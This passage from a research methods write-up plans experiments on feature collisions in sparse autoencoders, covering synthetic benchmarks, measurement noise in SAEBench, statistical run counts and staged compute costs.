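Experiments with planted features can show whether collisions concentrate among rare features, but only if they vary rarity and nesting separately. In Plascencia's data, nesting a feature also made it 32 times rarer. *SynthSAEBench* corrects for this by raising the probability of drawing a child feature. If a parent occurs on 10% of inputs and its child should occur on 2%, the generator draws the child with probability 20% and keeps it only when the parent is present. It also corrects for siblings that cannot occur together. An experimenter can therefore compare a nested and an unnested feature that occur equally often.

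The benchmark can't test whether curved features absorb extra latents, because every planted feature is a single direction. It can generate data with about a million features, but generation then slows from 300,000 samples a second to 7,000. It would have to generate about 51 billion samples for each of a million latents to fire 1.2 million times at an L0 of 25. That would take about 85 days on one GPU. Results at the widths of the largest public SAEs would still have to come from extrapolation or from language models.

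### Noise in the measurement itself

Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with each SAEBench test, changing only the test's random seed. Two single scores have to differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The required difference was 0.008 for probing with five latents, on a version of the test with 113 datasets. For spurious correlation removal with 10 latents, it was 0.031, and the average score was 0.174.

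Repeating the measurement doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing. When Chanin switched off 500 latents in the removal test, scores fell as SAEs trained longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With 10 latents, scores fell for two of the four SAEs. This weakens the earlier evidence that concepts become harder to remove in wider dictionaries, because that evidence came from the same test, usually with 20 latents. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, so the evidence on absorption is unaffected.

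A collision score should go through the same checks before anyone uses it to compare widths.

### How many runs are enough

Some questions concern events that either happen in a training run or don't, such as whether an SAE merges a particular pair of features. Turning round the zero-event bound from Plascencia's experiment gives the number of runs needed. To show with 95% confidence that the event's probability is below 1%, the number n of independent runs with no events must satisfy

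0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The experimenter therefore needs 299 runs with no events, or 473 if the event happens once, for each combination of settings. Covering all 64 combinations of width, L0 and training length would take at least 19,136 runs, so it makes sense to seek a bound this tight for only one or two of them.

Each training run should count as one sample, even though a single SAE has thousands of latents. Latents in one SAE share an initialization, training data and data order. They also affect each other, because once one latent learns a feature, the others are less likely to learn it. A bad initialization can therefore affect many latents.

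A standard correction shows how much this matters. If m latents from one run have an average correlation of ρ in whether they collide, they carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 latents and a correlation of only 0.01, this is 99. Seeing no collisions among 10,000 independent latents would put the rate below 0.03%, but 99 support a bound of only 3%. More latents would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed 100 per run. The correlation of 0.01 is an assumption, which repeated seeds would replace with an estimate.

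Comparing average collision rates takes far fewer runs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two widths requires about 16(σ/δ)² runs at each width, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. The absorption rates from Jin and colleagues imply a σ of roughly 0.02. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would then take 16 runs per width, and 0.04 would take about four. Five seeds are therefore enough to detect large effects in a single combination of settings. To detect smaller effects, the experimenter can pool the grid's 80 SAEs at each width if width has a similar effect across the other settings.

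### Stages, from cheapest to most expensive

1. **Rescore existing SAEs.** Gemma Scope 2 already has four widths at three L0 targets. Counting shared and duplicate latents in them, with repeated measurements and shuffled labels, takes no SAE training. It can't separate width from seed, but it can show whether there is a trend worth explaining.
2. **Calibrate the scores.** Perfect, random and deliberately damaged synthetic dictionaries need little or no training. Any score that fails on them should go no further.
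3. **Run many small SAEs.** At the speed of Plascencia's faster method, 299 SAEs with 256 latents would take about two and a half hours. TopK with a nearly correct L0 would be a better choice here than the original L1 penalty.
4. **Run the synthetic grid.** All 320 SAEs would take roughly 600 to 1,500 H100-hours, depending on how much of the published training time goes into generating data. Starting with an L0 of 25 alone would cost a quarter of that.
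5. **Train new SAEs on a language model.** Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100, an older GPU, for each SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Suppose the time depends only on the number of tokens. Four widths from 16,384 to 131,072, three L0 values and five seeds would then take 720 hours. Repeating one L0 with equal updates per latent would add 840 hours, most of it for the widest dictionary, which needs 4 billion tokens. A model with random weights and frozen SAEs would add more, so these baselines could start with only the narrowest and widest dictionaries.
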